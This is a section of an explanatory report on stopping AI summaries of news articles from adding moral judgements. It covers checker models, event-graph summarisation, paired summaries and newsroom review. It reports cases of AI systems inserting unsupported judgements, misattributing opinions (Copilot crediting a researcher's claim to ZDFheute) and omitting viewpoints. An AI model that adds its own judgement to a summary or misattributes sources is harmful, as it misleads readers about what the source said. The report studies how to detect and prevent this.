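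Quotation can't preserve all of an article's moral framing, because 84% of the labelled words are outside quotation marks, in the journalist's narration or in reported speech. A summary can attribute some of these words to the newspaper, as in "the paper's columnist calls the closure heartless".

### A second pass over the finished summary

Another model, or the same one with a new prompt, can check the finished summary against the article using the five steps for human checkers. This keeps morality out of the prompt used to write the summary, where mentioning it might do harm.

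Norwegian newspapers already use a second model on a large scale, though for a different job. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, describes how the newspaper VG uses a model to suggest headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, this checker rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. This shows that a second pass is practical, but not how many of the rejections were right or whether the checker would detect an added moral judgement.

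A less specific check, such as asking a model to pick the fairest of several summaries, can fail. Huang and colleagues tried this with the largest model in each of three families. With Llama, the chosen summaries were better on one measure of fairness and about the same on the rest. With Gemma, they were worse on most measures, and with Qwen, almost nothing changed. A model may be better at finding one unsupported word, since that task is narrower, but nobody seems to have tested this on moral additions.

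Existing detectors of moral wording raise many false alarms. These matter less when correcting summaries than when counting added judgements, provided that flagged wording is replaced with the article's own. If the checker wrongly flags a fair paraphrase, the only effect is to bring the summary a little closer to the article. Deleting flagged wording is riskier, as the shelter vote shows.

Suppose a summariser turns the longer Mill Street report into this: "The council took the cruel decision, by 7 votes to 4, to abandon homeless people at the Mill Street shelter." The table applies the second pass to this sentence, and then the rule on quotation.

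| Flagged word | Support in the report | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "abandon" | None: the reporter wrote "close" | Restore "close the shelter" |
| "cruel" | Only in Adler's quotation | Remove it from the narration and quote Adler by name |

The repaired summary reads: "The council voted 7–4 to close the Mill Street homeless shelter. Ruth Adler, who runs a housing charity, called the closure 'a cruel betrayal of people with nowhere else to go'." A checker that only deleted words would have removed "cruel" and lost Adler's view. If the summariser had worked from the short report, which doesn't quote Adler, deleting "cruel" would have been right.

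### Neutral summaries from several outlets

If several outlets cover the same event, a summariser can compare their accounts and keep what they share. Lei and Huang (2025) developed a method for this in *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs*. They used groups of three articles, each group covering one American political story from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, along with an expert's neutral summary.

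Their software builds a graph of the events in the three articles. Within each article, it links two events if one follows, causes or contains the other, or if they are the same event. It also links mentions of the same event across articles, which shows what all three outlets reported and what only one did. A classifier trained on EMONA adds a moral label to each event. The summariser then receives the graph both as a written table and as a set of numbers that the researchers trained it to use.

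In one example, the left-leaning article on Donald Trump's travel ban described him as challenging "the constitutional checks on his power". Without the graph, Llama-2 repeated this judgement as fact. With the graph, it wrote that a federal court had blocked the ban and denied a request to reinstate it. The next table gives the automatic scores, where lower is better. For the GPT models, which the researchers did not train, "with graph" means that they prompted the model to work out the graph before writing.

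| Summariser | Emotional wording | One-sided content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.52 | 77.25 |
| GPT-3.5 with one example | 4.08 | 44.29 |
| GPT-3.5 with graph | 3.62 | 32.37 |
| GPT-4 | 5.34 | 75.86 |
| GPT-4 with graph | 3.60 | 31.77 |
| Llama-2, trained on the task | 2.81 | 30.30 |
| Llama-2, trained on the task, with graph | 2.46 | 27.89 |

The graph helped every model, but a single example of a good neutral summary gave GPT-3.5 most of the improvement with much less work. The moral labels also helped without the links. When Lei and Huang gave Llama-2 only the events and their moral labels, the score for emotional wording fell from 2.81 to 2.51, close to the result for the whole graph. Human raters also rated the wording of Llama-2's summaries as less biased with the graph (91% against 83%, where higher is better). Judging by the percentages, each system received only about 40 ratings,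 so this is weak evidence.

The method deliberately removes the outlets' moral framing, so it suits readers who want to know what happened rather than how a newspaper saw it. It also needs several outlets, and the Mill Street vote may have only one reporter covering it. Using several articles doesn't guarantee balance either. Huang and colleagues found that models summarising groups of articles tended to underrepresent centrist views and overrepresent partisan ones.

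### Two summaries side by side

Liscio and colleagues suggest showing readers a neutral summary next to one that preserves the article's framing, though they did not test this. Readers could then see both what happened and how the journalist presented it.

*AutoJourn* (2026) describes a related system that writes one summary for each side of a debate and a third that merges them. Its developers had a language model assess whether the summaries were faithful and distinct, and ran the text through Grammarly, a writing tool, to check fluency. Neither check tests what readers would do with the summaries. The developers note that no established benchmark exists for summaries of this kind.

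Showing readers two summaries, one neutral and one that keeps the journalist's framing, could expose an added judgement or make it more convincing. If one says "close" and the other "abandon", an alert reader may open the article to see which word the reporter used. But if the second is labelled as the journalist's framing, she has good reason to believe that "abandon" was the journalist's word. The summary that keeps the framing therefore needs the strictest checking, and it should link each judgement to the passage it came from. Two summaries also double the reading for people who wanted to save time, and many may read only the first.

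A useful trial would show some readers the pair of summaries and others a single summary, then ask both groups what view the newspaper takes of the closure. Researchers should deliberately add a judgement that isn't in the article to some of the framing-preserving summaries, to test whether seeing the pair helps readers notice it.

### What newsrooms and product makers can do

The EBU and BBC toolkit includes a checklist for opinions. An assistant should make clear whether a statement is fact or opinion, credit each opinion to the right person or organisation, and separate its sources' statements from its own. It should clearly label any editorialising it adds. Copilot broke the rule on crediting opinions when it told the German broadcaster ZDF that "an analysis by ZDFheute" had linked climate change to a higher risk of forest fires. The claim came from a researcher at Imperial College London.

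The checklist suits answers to questions better than summaries. "In this assistant's view, the council abandoned homeless people" would satisfy the rule on signposting, but a person who asked for a summary of the Mill Street report didn't ask for the assistant's view. Summaries should leave the judgement out. The toolkit also treats the opposite error, omitting an important viewpoint, as a failure. In one case, Copilot used a report of a radio debate between two opposing speakers but mentioned only one side.

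Newsrooms can also have a person check every summary. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, notes that newsroom AI policies generally call for human supervision and verification, but few turn these into concrete steps. At the Norwegian daily *Bergens Tidende*, an AI model writes a short version of each finished story, then the reporter checks it, and then an editor does. The newspaper's development editor told Trattner that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's takes a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. He guesses that one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missed main point.

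These are one editor's estimates, and the newspaper helps to fund Trattner's research centre. Still, the reporter is the right person to check for added judgement. She knows that she wrote "close", and probably why, so she should notice "abandon" in the summary. An editor who hasn't read the full story may think it is just a lively verb.

The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (2026) examines the limits of human review through interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics. Most newsrooms still treat human review as their main safeguard, but checking tires people out. The Indian news site Scroll has capped the amount of AI-assisted work its staff have to review. The article also cites experiments with 1,372 people, who often adopted an AI system's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong. A tired editor may stay more attentive with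 a specific task, such as comparing the main verbs in the summary with those in the story, than with a general request to check the summary.

Labelling AI text takes less work than reviewing it, and European law now requires some labels. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations have had to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest since 2 August 2026, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who helped to develop the accompanying code of practice, questions how this exception will work, because reviewers can easily skip checking the sources.

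A reader could not tell from an "AI-generated" label alone whether "abandon" came from the newspaper. A label reading "The newspaper did not write or check this summary" would be more helpful, especially if each sentence linked to its source passage. Scroll is developing a format that could support such links by attaching information about origin, attribution and editorial context to individual sentences of a story. A summariser could then, in principle, receive Adler's words already marked as hers.

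Product makers and large newsrooms should also examine summaries in bulk. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, told the Reuters Institute that some biases become visible only across thousands of texts. An editor reading one summary can correct "abandon" but can't tell whether the summariser uses the word mostly for one party's decisions.
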